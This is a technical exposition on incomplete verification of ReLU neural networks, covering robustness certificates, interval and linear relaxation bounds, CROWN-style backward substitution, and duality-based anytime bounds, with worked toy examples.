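# Incomplete verification of neural networks: linear relaxation, convex bounds and solvers stopped early

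## Robustness certificates and worst-case loss

Neural network verification proves mathematical statements about a trained network's outputs. Its most studied problem concerns image classifiers, which can switch from a right answer to a wrong one when an image changes too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. A robustness certificate is a proof that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of a given input. Exact methods can take impractically long, so many tools use an incomplete method instead. They check a simpler approximation that includes every output the network could produce, which leaves some true statements unproved.

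### The verification problem

A feedforward ReLU network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and passes every resulting number through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

z₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁), z₂ = max(0, W₂z₁ + b₂), and so on up to f(x) = W_L z_{L−1} + b_L

The last layer has no ReLU. In a classifier it outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Apart from the ReLUs' kinks at zero, the whole computation is linear. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that without the kinks, ordinary linear programming would solve the verification problem.

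The perturbation region is the set of inputs that the certificate covers. Usually it is an ℓ∞ ball around the original input x, which contains every input x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i, so each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, common choices are ε = 0.1 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 2/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where 1/255 is one step of brightness in an ordinary image file. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) also restricts the ball to valid images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The region contains too many images to check one by one. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and moving each of them up or down by exactly ε already gives about 10²³⁶ images.

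A small ℓ∞ ball is a convenient region to certify, but the certificate doesn't cover many other input changes that can fool a network. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) mentions two of them: a pair of manufactured glasses that broke a face recognition system, and simple rotations that fooled convolutional networks.

Let y be the correct class. The margin over a rival class j is the difference of the two scores:

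mⱼ(x′) = f_y(x′) − fⱼ(x′)

A positive margin means that the rival does not win. The network is robust around x exactly when the smallest margin m*, taken over all rivals j and all inputs x′ in the perturbation region, is positive. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) states the problem this way. In practice a verifier runs one minimization per rival, or nine for a classifier of ten digits. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) uses a more general form, in which the output must lie in a set Y for every input in a set X. This form also covers properties such as safety limits on a controller.

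One can run the same test with the predicted class instead of the correct one. The certificate then shows that the prediction stays constant across the region, although Wong and Kolter note that it may be wrong.

### Bounds from two sides

Computing m* exactly is hard, but bounding it from above and below is easy. The margin at any input in the region is an upper bound, because the minimum cannot exceed it. A relaxation gives a lower bound by minimizing over a larger set, which contains every output the network can produce on the region and perhaps some it cannot. Enlarging the set cannot raise the minimum.

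A toy network from Bunel and colleagues shows both. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden units:

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂), b = max(0, −x₁ − x₂), output = −a − b

The task is to prove that the output always exceeds −5, so the margin is 5 − a − b. At the input (2, 2), a = 4 and b = 0, so the margin is 1 and its minimum is at most 1. Simple interval arithmetic gives a lower bound. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, so a and b each lie between 0 and 4, and the margin is at least 5 − 4 − 4 = −3. The true minimum is 1. The interval bound is lower because it allows a and b to both equal 4, although one of them is always zero. Interval arithmetic discards the fact that the two units share their inputs. Tighter relaxations, which enclose each ReLU in a few linear inequalities, keep more of that information.

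Moving the threshold produces every kind of outcome from the same two calculations:

| Property to prove | Margin at (2, 2) | Lower bound from intervals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| output > −9 | 5 | 1 | certified |
| output > −5 | 1 | −3 | unknown, though true |
| output > −3 | −1 | −5 | counterexample |

Much of the literature works with losses instead of margins. A loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on an input, and the worst-case loss is the largest loss that any input in the perturbation region can cause. The two bounds carry over with their directions reversed: a concrete input gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a relaxation gives an upper bound. Wong and Kolter prove the upper bound for losses that meet two conditions. The loss must not fall when a rival's score rises, and it must stay the same when one adds a constant to all the scores at once.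 Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, meets both, since it depends on the margins alone:

loss = log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ))

Replacing each margin with a lower bound can only make this expression larger. If the toy margin were over a single rival, the bounds of −3 and 1 would place the worst-case loss between 0.31 and 3.05, and the true value would be 0.31. With several rivals there is some extra slack even when every minimum margin is exact, because the formula combines the minima as if a single input reached them all, but the input that most favours one rival need not most favour another.

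Picking concrete inputs at random gives poor bounds, so researchers search for bad ones. The standard search is the PGD attack (projected gradient descent), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out as a way to approximate the worst-case loss. Each step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ)))

The attack computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input and moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. It then applies Π, which moves any pixel outside the perturbation region back to its edge. It repeats these steps many times, often from several random starting points.

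Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient methods would not find much higher losses. They also conceded that the true maximum might be much higher, at isolated inputs that gradient methods do not reach. Tjeng and colleagues, using an exact solver, did find adversarial examples that PGD had missed. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) notes that attack-based testing in general can find adversarial examples but can never prove that none exist.

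### Soundness, completeness and the answer "unknown"

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. A method based on bounds is sound if its computed lower bound never exceeds m*, because a positive bound then implies that m* is positive. A very loose bound is still sound, but it certifies fewer inputs than a tighter one.

A verifier is complete if it settles every question given enough time. The term "incomplete verifier" usually means one that is sound but may answer "unknown" however long it runs. The exact problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result Salman and colleagues credit to Katz and colleagues, among others, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. Complete verifiers do exist, and most use either branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, or general-purpose solvers. Tjeng and colleagues observe that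 a complete verifier under a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only some of the queries. Unlike an incomplete verifier, it can resolve more if the limit is longer.

There are then three possible answers: certified, counterexample and unknown. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, whereas trusting a certificate requires trusting the verifier's mathematics and code. The rules of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, reflect this. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns ten points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown", a crash or a timeout earns nothing. When two tools disagree, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, place the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation. The competition's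 files describe the counterexample and not the desired property, so "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that the tool has proved the property, and "sat" means that it has found a violation.

"Unknown" means that the lower bound is zero or below and nobody has found a counterexample, so it is not evidence that the network is vulnerable. In the middle row of the table above, the property holds by a comfortable margin, yet the interval method cannot prove it. Some authors label the outcome differently. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, a method that over-approximates the set of possible outputs may return "violated" when only the over-approximation extends outside the permitted set. Such a result is no more evidence of vulnerability than "unknown" is.

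The words "sound" and "complete" need similar care, because some papers come close to swapping them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the common definitions, under which a sound algorithm is right whenever it declares a property true and a complete one declares every true property true. It also warns that other definitions are in use. Bunel and colleagues call an algorithm "unsound" if it can only prove some of the false properties false, which is a fair description of an attack. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) calls an algorithm complete if it is right every time it reports a violation. By that definition, a plain search for adversarial examples counts as "complete verification" even though it never certifies anything. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) likewise describes a complete method as one that prevents false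 alarms but may miss violations. It therefore helps to check which error a paper means to exclude before relying on either word.

Randomized smoothing is also called certification, but it gives a different kind of guarantee. The method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) certifies a new classifier that returns the original network's most frequent answer under random noise. The method estimates those frequencies by sampling, so its certificates hold only at a chosen level of confidence, as *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) states.

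### From single inputs to a test set

Researchers usually run a verifier over a test set and report the verified accuracy, also called certified accuracy, rather than individual certificates. Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. The corresponding unknown quantity is the robust error, the true share of test inputs for which the network misclassifies some point in the perturbation region, possibly the original input itself.

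Suppose that a test set has N inputs. The network gets A of them wrong, either outright or under an attack that succeeded. The verifier certifies C of them, and U remain unresolved. Then

A/N ≤ robust error ≤ 1 − C/N = (A + U)/N

The interval has width U/N, so each timeout widens it by 1/N. The same arithmetic explains why accuracy under attack is never below certified accuracy, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes.

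Tjeng and colleagues ran their exact solver on an MNIST network trained against PGD, with ε = 0.1 and a limit of 1,200 seconds per input. They could only narrow the network's robust error to between 4.21% and 7.21%, because the solver ran out of time on about 300 of the 10,000 test images.

On a smaller network, also trained against PGD, the solver finished every image and found a robust error of exactly 9.74%. PGD had found errors on 9.03% of the images, and the best earlier relaxation had left 15.41% without a certificate. About nine in ten of the images that neither method could settle turned out to be robust. The proportion may differ on other networks, but on this one, counting every uncertified image as an error would have overstated the robust error by more than half.

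The interval can also be so wide that it hardly constrains the robust error. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD at ε = 2/255. The network kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used suite of attacks, but a branch-and-bound verifier with up to ten minutes per image certified six of the first 500 images (1.2%). Its robust error is therefore between roughly 27% and 99%. A second network of the same architecture, which De Palma trained partly on the kind of bounds the verifier uses, had 70.71% accuracy under attack and 64.4% certified accuracy, so its robust error is between roughly 29% and 36%.

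Two practices in the literature can make such comparisons misleading. One is computing the two ends of the interval on different images, as De Palma does openly to save time. For one network on TinyImageNet, a harder image set, certified accuracy is 32.6% and accuracy under attack is 32.30%, which could not happen if both were measured on the same images. The other is loose naming, as when Wong and Kolter use "robust error" for the share of inputs without a certificate, which is the upper end of the interval. Their MNIST network has a "robust error" of 5.82% in that sense, while PGD reaches 4.11%, and the true value lies between the two.

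## How linear relaxation bounds the output of a ReLU network

A verifier certifies an input by finding a positive lower bound on every margin. Linear relaxation computes lower bounds by replacing each ReLU with linear inequalities and combining them across the layers. The result is a linear function of the input, which is easy to minimize.

The derivation needs slightly different notation from the one above. From here on, z is the number that enters a ReLU and h = max(0, z) is the number that leaves it. In layer k,

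z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾, h⁽ᵏ⁾ = max(0, z⁽ᵏ⁾), h⁽⁰⁾ = x

A small network will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and three hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 2)

There is one rival class, and the margin over it is m = 4.5 − h₁ − h₂ − h₃.

This network is small enough to solve by hand. The sum h₁ + h₂ equals |x₁ − x₂|, and h₃ equals x₁ + x₂ + 2, which is never negative on this region. Since |x₁ − x₂| + x₁ + x₂ is twice the larger input, m = 2.5 − 2max(x₁, x₂). The margin is smallest, at 0.5, when either input equals 1. The network is robust on the whole region, so a good verifier should certify it.

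### Interval propagation

The cheapest method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network and computes these limits layer by layer, from the input to the output. Its usual name is interval bound propagation, or IBP. Suppose that the numbers entering a linear layer lie between p and q, coordinate by coordinate. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the limits on the layer's output:

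lower limit of z = W⁺p + W⁻q + b

upper limit of z = W⁺q + W⁻p + b

Here W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, each with zeros elsewhere. The split is necessary because multiplying by a negative weight turns the largest input into the smallest product. The ReLU step is simpler because the function never decreases. If z lies between l and u, then h lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, counts four matrix-vector products per layer, so bounding the network takes about as much computation as running it a few times.

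In the example, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ both lie between −2 and 2, and x₁ + x₂ + 2 lies between 0 and 4. Hence h₁ and h₂ are at most 2, h₃ is at most 4, and the margin is at least 4.5 − 2 − 2 − 4 = −3.5. Each of the three upper bounds is exact, but the resulting bound on the margin is loose because no input reaches all three: h₁ = 2 requires the input (1, −1), h₂ = 2 requires (−1, 1), and h₃ = 4 requires (1, 1).

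A deep network repeats this error at every layer. Wong and Kolter measured the effect on a network with random weights, two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons, at ε = 0.05. The true range of the first output was 1.81 to 1.85, but interval bounds gave −11.68 to 13.47, a range more than 600 times as wide. The linear relaxation described next stayed close to the true range, though it became much weaker on the same kind of network as ε grew. Wong and Kolter also caution against reading much into results from random networks.

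### The triangle relaxation

Unlike interval propagation, linear relaxation keeps some of the connection between a ReLU's input and its output. This requires intermediate bounds, which are limits l ≤ z ≤ u on the input z of each hidden ReLU that hold throughout the perturbation region.

If l ≥ 0, then h = z everywhere in the region, and if u ≤ 0, then h = 0. In both cases the neuron is stable and needs no approximation, because it acts as a linear function. An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u, so it may be on for some inputs in the region and off for others. In the example, h₃ is stable, and h₁ and h₂ are unstable.

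The graph of an unstable ReLU is a bent line, which no set of linear inequalities describes exactly. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, enclosed it with three:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Together these constraints describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The two lower sides are the ReLU's graph. The upper side is the chord that joins the graph's endpoints, and the graph never rises above it because the ReLU is convex. Every pair (z, h) that the neuron can produce therefore lies in the triangle. The three corners are on the graph, so any convex set that contains the graph also contains the whole triangle. This makes the triangle the tightest convex relaxation of one ReLU on a known interval.

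The area between the ReLU graph and the chord measures how loose the relaxation is. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any value up to −ul/(u − l), which is 1 when l = −2 and u = 2. This excess grows as the interval widens, so tighter intermediate bounds give a tighter relaxation.

Ehlers combined the triangles for all the neurons with the equations of the linear layers and the limits on the input. Minimizing the margin under these constraints is a linear program (LP), which general LP solvers can handle. Every run of the network on an allowed input satisfies the constraints, so the LP's minimum can't exceed the true minimum margin.

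For the example network, the LP's minimum is −1.5, at the input (1, 1) with h₁ = h₂ = 1 and h₃ = 4. In the real network, h₁ and h₂ are both zero at this input. The relaxation allows each to be 1 too large, and these two errors account for the entire relaxation gap between −1.5 and 0.5.

### Backward substitution

An LP for a network has a variable for every neuron, and a classifier needs a separate LP for every rival of every image. Wong and Kolter judged this impractical with standard solvers. Faster methods keep the chord above the ReLU and replace the two lower sides with a single line:

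h ≥ αz, with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The line αz is a valid lower bound on the ReLU's output for any slope α between 0 and 1, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. Slopes of 0 and 1 give the two lower sides of the triangle relaxation, and each neuron can have a different slope.

With one line below each ReLU and one above it, a verifier can work back from the output to the input without a solver. It starts from the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer, m = Σ wⱼhⱼ + c, and replaces every hⱼ with a line in zⱼ. The sign of wⱼ decides which line keeps the result a lower bound:

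| Coefficient | Line used | Resulting inequality |
|---|---|---|
| wⱼ ≥ 0 | lower line | wⱼhⱼ ≥ wⱼαⱼzⱼ |
| wⱼ < 0 | chord | wⱼhⱼ ≥ wⱼuⱼ(zⱼ − lⱼ)/(uⱼ − lⱼ) |

To bound the margin from below, the verifier needs a lower bound on hⱼ when its coefficient is positive. Multiplying by a negative coefficient reverses the inequality, so in that case the verifier needs an upper bound instead. Using the wrong line can produce a false certificate. For example, if the margin were 1 − h₁, substituting the lower line h₁ ≥ 0 would suggest that the margin is always at least 1, but at the input (1, −1) it is −1.

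The verifier then replaces each zⱼ with its formula in terms of the previous layer, which is exact, collects the coefficients and repeats the procedure until only the inputs remain. In the example all three coefficients are −1. The chords are h₁ ≤ z₁/2 + 1 and h₂ ≤ z₂/2 + 1, and the stable neuron has h₃ = z₃. Therefore

m ≥ 4.5 − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1) − z₃ = 2.5 − (z₁ + z₂)/2 − z₃

Since z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁, their sum is zero, and z₃ = x₁ + x₂ + 2. This leaves

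m ≥ 0.5 − x₁ − x₂

Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic here because it lets z₁ and z₂ cancel. Interval arithmetic keeps only the range of each, from −2 to 2, and so misses the cancellation. *Verified SHAP* (2026) states more generally that linear bound propagation adds no error when one linear function follows another. All of the method's error comes from the unstable neurons.

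The last step minimizes a linear function a·x′ + c over the perturbation region. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x every coordinate moves independently, and the worst choice lowers the i-th term by ε|aᵢ|. The minimum is therefore

a·x + c − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)

In the example, the centre is the origin, ε = 1 and a = (−1, −1), so the bound is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. If the region also excludes invalid pixel values, each coordinate has its own lower and upper limits, and the minimum uses the lower limit where aᵢ is positive and the upper limit where it is negative. If another norm defines the region, a different norm of a replaces the sum of absolute values.

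The procedure has several names. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (2022) uses "symbolic-bound propagation", *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) uses "symbolic bound tightening", and other papers use "LiRPA", short for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis.

### Why the bound is sound

The example has one hidden layer, whose intermediate bounds are exact. In a deeper network, the method relies on intermediate bounds that it computed by relaxation, so proving soundness requires induction over the layers.

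The inputs of the first layer's ReLUs are linear functions of x, and the formula above gives their exact minimum and maximum. Now suppose that the intermediate bounds of layers 1 to k − 1 are valid, and let t be the input of any ReLU in layer k. By definition t is a linear function of the outputs of layer k − 1. Suppose that backward substitution has reached layer i and that

t ≥ Σ wⱼhⱼ + c

holds at every input in the perturbation region, where the hⱼ are the outputs of layer i. At each of these inputs zⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, so the two lines really do enclose hⱼ. Choosing between them by the sign of wⱼ gives

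t ≥ Σ wⱼ(dⱼzⱼ + eⱼ) + c

where dⱼ and eⱼ are the slope and intercept of the chosen line. Writing each zⱼ in terms of layer i − 1 changes no values, so the inequality has its original form again, one layer closer to the input. Once it reaches the input, its minimum over the region is a valid lower limit for t. The same procedure applied to −t gives the upper limit. All the intermediate bounds of layer k are then valid, and the induction continues up to the margin, which acts as one more neuron at the end.

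The proof holds for any slope α with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 and any valid intermediate bounds. A poor slope or loose intermediate bounds weaken the output bound but don't make it false. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, which computers don't normally use.

Linear relaxation works for any function that can be bounded by a line below it and a line above it, not just the ReLU. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, apply the same scheme to any computation made of simple operations with known linear bounds. For a sine they use tangents and secants, and for a product of two variables they use planes called McCormick envelopes. This lets them bound a neural controller together with the equations of the system it controls.

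### Which method uses which lines

Most of the well-known linear verifiers fit this scheme. They differ mainly in the lower sides they use for an unstable ReLU and in how they compute the result:

| Method | Lower side of an unstable ReLU | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | h ≥ 0, with h ≤ u in place of the chord | one forward pass |
| Triangle LP | both h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z | general LP solver |
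| Dual network, Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Neurify | a line parallel to the chord | propagation through the layers |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | slope 0 or 1, whichever encloses less area | backward substitution |
| α-CROWN | any slope from 0 to 1, chosen by optimization | repeated backward substitution |

Ehlers used the LP inside a complete solver, which computed the first intermediate bounds with interval arithmetic. The solver then minimized and maximized every neuron's value with the LP, rebuilt the triangles from the improved bounds, and could repeat the cycle. It also added the condition it was searching for, such as a wrong classification, to the constraints. The bounds then hold only for inputs that meet this condition, which is enough when the aim is to find such an input or prove that none exists.

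Wong and Kolter derived backward substitution from the LP's dual problem, a companion problem in which any admissible choice of variables gives a valid lower bound. They showed that these variables follow the equations of a network run in reverse. At each hidden neuron a value ν̂ = Wᵀν arrives from the layer above, and the neuron passes on

- ν = 0 if it is always off,
- ν = ν̂ if it is always on,
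- ν = ν̂·u/(u − l) if it is unstable and ν̂ is positive,
- ν = αν̂ if it is unstable and ν̂ is zero or negative.

These are the rules of the previous section with the sign reversed, because ν̂ is minus the coefficient of h. In the example, ν̂ is 1 at all three neurons, ν is ½, ½ and 1, and the value at the input is (1, 1), the negative of the coefficients (−1, −1) found above. Adding the constant terms gives −1.5 again. The computation closely resembles backpropagation, which computes gradients in training. Wong and Kolter fix α at u/(u − l), the slope of the chord, so the backward pass becomes a linear function.

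Salman and colleagues put three other methods, Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify, in the same group because they also use two parallel lines. The lines enclose a parallelogram, which is a simple kind of zonotope.

CROWN and DeepPoly drop the requirement that the lines be parallel. The area between the chord and the lower line is

(u − l)(u − α(u + l))/2

so it is smallest at α = 1 if u exceeds −l, and at α = 0 if −l exceeds u. For l = −1 and u = 3, a slope of 1 encloses an area of 2, the parallel line encloses 3, and a slope of 0 encloses 6. The paper that introduced CROWN, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), treats Fast-Lin as a special case and reports tighter certificates from the adaptive choice. Two research groups arrived at the same method: *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) calls DeepPoly mathematically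 identical to CROWN.

Li and colleagues compare the computation needed for one backward substitution to that for one gradient, which is fair once the intermediate bounds are available. Computing those bounds by the same method takes a backward substitution for every hidden neuron. In a network with L layers of d neurons each, the substitutions for a whole layer can be done together by multiplying d-by-d matrices, which takes about d³ operations for each layer crossed. The total grows as L²d³, whereas running the network takes about Ld² operations.

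Wong and Kolter's version needs a pass for every input dimension and another for every unstable neuron. They said these passes scaled worst of all the steps and considered them infeasible for ImageNet, a dataset of large photographs. Stable neurons add neither relaxation error nor extra passes.

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* ranks interval propagation as the fastest and loosest method, DeepPoly as intermediate, and α-CROWN as the slowest of the three and the tightest of all incomplete verifiers. The last claim is too broad because relaxations that treat several neurons jointly, or that use semidefinite programming, can be tighter than any method in the table, though they usually take more computation.

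### Choosing the slopes

Enclosing less area at each neuron doesn't guarantee a better bound on the output. Consider a function of one input x between −1 and 1:

g(x) = max(0, x) − ½max(0, x + 1) + ½

The ReLU on x + 1 is stable, so g(x) = max(0, x) − x/2 = |x|/2, and the true minimum is 0. The ReLU on x is unstable and has a positive coefficient, so backward substitution uses the lower line and obtains

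g(x) ≥ (α − ½)x ≥ −|α − ½|

Slopes of 0 and 1, the two candidates in CROWN and DeepPoly, both give −½. The older parallel line, with a slope of ½, gives the exact answer, even though it encloses no less area. The best slope depends on everything the network does with the neuron's output, which a rule based on one neuron at a time cannot take into account.

α-CROWN treats the slopes as variables to optimize. In this method, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, introduced, the computer differentiates the final bound with respect to every α, moves each α in the direction that raises the bound, and returns any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end. (The paper's formula for the lower bound has a minimum over α, which would select the loosest bound; the discussion around it makes clear that the authors intend the maximum.) Every step produces a valid bound,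 so the optimization need not converge. Xu and colleagues put the method at one to two orders of magnitude faster than solving an LP, because it runs on graphics processors.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Beta-CROWN* that, if the intermediate bounds stay fixed, the best slopes give exactly the LP's minimum. A single line below each ReLU therefore gives as tight a bound as the full triangle, provided that the optimization finds those slopes.

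α-CROWN cannot improve the bound in the running example. Both unstable neurons have negative coefficients, so only their chords enter the bound, and the chords have no free slope to optimize. The neurons' intermediate bounds are already exact. The LP and α-CROWN both return −1.5. Closing the gap requires either splitting the problem into cases or relaxing h₁ and h₂ jointly.

### Optimizing the intermediate bounds

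In deeper networks, α-CROWN can give tighter output bounds than an LP whose intermediate bounds are fixed. The slopes in early layers affect the intermediate bounds l and u in later layers, which determine the triangles there. Improving a slope can narrow a later triangle or make an unstable neuron stable.

Adding a second hidden layer to the function g shows how. Let the margin be

m = max(0, g + 1) − max(0, g) − 0.9

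Since g is never negative, m equals 0.1 at every input. Now suppose that a verifier computes the limits on g with a slope of 0 or 1. The lower limit is then −½, as shown above, and the chord gives an upper limit of ½. The ReLU on g + 1 is stable, but the one on g appears unstable, and its chord is g/2 + ¼. The verifier obtains

m ≥ (g + 1) − (g/2 + ¼) − 0.9 = g/2 − 0.15

If the verifier continues back to x with a lower slope of 0 or 1 for the ReLU on x, g is bounded below by −½ and the output by −0.40. An LP includes both lower constraints of that ReLU, which together rule out negative g and raise the output bound to −0.15. That still doesn't certify the property, because the chord g/2 + ¼ was computed from the old lower limit of −½ on g, which stays fixed while the LP runs. If the verifier instead uses a slope of ½ when it calculates that limit, the limit rises to 0. The ReLU on g is then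 stable, g cancels, and the output bound is the exact value of 0.1.

An LP solver can't make this improvement within the same problem. The chord's coefficients depend on the limits l and u, so treating the limits as variables would mean multiplying variables together, and the problem would no longer be linear. A new LP with the improved limits would also find 0.1. The advantage is therefore only over an LP whose limits are fixed in advance. Ehlers's method, which solves LPs for every neuron, also improves the limits but takes much more computation.

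Xu and colleagues plot this effect for one verification problem. At first, the LP gives much tighter bounds than bound propagation with slopes set by a simple rule. As the optimization proceeds, bound propagation becomes tighter than this LP, and a second LP built from the optimized intermediate bounds is slightly tighter still.

In the joint optimization, every hidden neuron would ideally have its own set of slopes for its lower limit and another for its upper limit. With three hidden layers of 1,000 unstable neurons each, the intermediate bounds alone would require six million variables. Wang and colleagues let all the neurons in a layer share their slopes, which reduces the number to 6,000. The problem is not convex, so the search may miss the best combination of slopes, but every bound it finds is still valid.

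When a verifier divides a problem into thousands of cases, recomputing the intermediate bounds for each one usually takes too much computation. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), existing implementations compute these bounds once at the start, for example with α-CROWN, and then optimize only the final layer. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, the paper reports that recomputing the bounds can take 10 seconds per case. Its faster alternative uses known linear constraints to shrink the box of possible inputs, then minimizes the stored linear functions over the smaller box. This takes 0.3 seconds but doesn't improve the functions themselves.

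### From margins to worst-case loss

Cross-entropy depends on the margins alone, so the lower bounds carry over to the loss directly. If a verifier has proved mⱼ(x′) ≥ m̲ⱼ for every rival j and every input x′ in the perturbation region, then

worst-case loss ≤ log(1 + Σ exp(−m̲ⱼ))

Wong and Kolter compute all the lower bounds together by starting the backward pass from a matrix with one column per rival class. Starting from the margins matters because bounding the two scores separately and subtracting the results would repeat interval propagation's mistake of treating a hidden neuron that contributes to both scores as if it could take a different value in each.

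An upper bound on the loss below log 2, or about 0.69, certifies robustness, because if any m̲ⱼ were zero or negative, exp(−m̲ⱼ) would be at least 1 and the bound would be at least log 2. An input can still be certified when the bound on the loss is higher. For example, nine rivals and a lower bound of 2 on every margin give a certified input with a loss bound of about 0.80.

In the running example there is only one rival, and the formula reduces to log(1 + exp(−m̲)):

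| Calculation | Minimum margin | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | at least −3.5 | at most 3.53 |
| Linear relaxation | at least −1.5 | at most 1.70 |
| Exact | 0.5 | 0.47 |

Linear relaxation halves the interval method's bound on the loss, and the result is still more than three times the true value.

The relaxation also bounds the margin from above. Exchanging the roles of the two lines, and giving h₁ and h₂ the same slope, yields m ≤ 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, which is at most 4.5 on the region. The loss is therefore at least log(1 + exp(−4.5)), or about 0.011, at every input. This is a valid lower bound on the worst-case loss, but it is useless because running the network at the centre of the region gives a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.079. In any network, an upper bound on the margin over the region is at least as large as the margin at each input, so the loss it implies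 can't be higher than the loss at any of those inputs.

Minimizing the upper linear function gives a sharper bound than maximizing it. In the example its minimum is 0.5, at (1, 1), so the true minimum margin is at most 0.5, and here that bound is exact. Running the network at the input where the linear function is smallest gives a bound at least as good, because the network's margin there is at most the function's value. The lower bound on worst-case loss therefore comes from concrete inputs, not from the relaxation. In the example, the input (1, 1) gives a lower bound of 0.47 on the worst-case loss, and the linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.70.

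## Why a solver stopped early can still give a valid bound

In the running example, linear relaxation gives a lower bound of −1.5 on a margin whose true minimum is 0.5. A verifier can often improve such a bound by computing for longer, but it may run out of time. If it stops while optimizing a single relaxation, its current value is a valid bound when it comes from the dual problem. Branch and bound divides the perturbation region into cases, and stopping it early still gives a valid bound as long as every case has a valid bound.

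### Weak duality

Let p* be the minimum of a function f(v) over all points v in a set S that satisfy some equations gᵢ(v) = 0 and some inequalities cⱼ(v) ≤ 0. Duality removes these constraints and adds each one to the objective, multiplied by a number called its multiplier. The multiplier λᵢ of an equation may take any value, but the multiplier βⱼ of an inequality must be zero or positive. Multipliers that obey this rule are admissible. The dual function is

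D(λ, β) = min over v in S of [ f(v) + Σ λᵢgᵢ(v) + Σ βⱼcⱼ(v) ]

Weak duality means that D(λ, β) ≤ p* for every admissible λ and β. If a point v in S satisfies all the constraints, the λ terms are zero and the β terms are zero or negative, so the expression in brackets is at most f(v). D is the minimum of that expression over all of S, which includes v, so D is at most f(v). This holds for every such v, including the one that minimizes f, so D ≤ p*.

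The proof works even if f is nonconvex and the multipliers are poor, but it requires the exact minimum over S or a lower bound on it. Verifiers therefore use an S that makes this minimum trivial to compute, usually a box that gives each variable its own interval.

### Anytime bounds from the dual

An anytime bound is valid whenever the computation stops. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) obtains such bounds by applying weak duality to the network's equations. The paper maximizes the violation of a property, so its bounds are upper bounds; this report reverses the signs to match the margin.

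For the running example, S contains every combination of inputs between −1 and 1 and hidden values within their intermediate bounds. The multipliers λⱼ belong to the ReLU equations and μⱼ to the linear ones:

D = min of [ 4.5 − h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + Σ λⱼ(hⱼ − max(0, zⱼ)) + μ₁(z₁ − x₁ + x₂) + μ₂(z₂ − x₂ + x₁) + μ₃(z₃ − x₁ − x₂ − 2) ]

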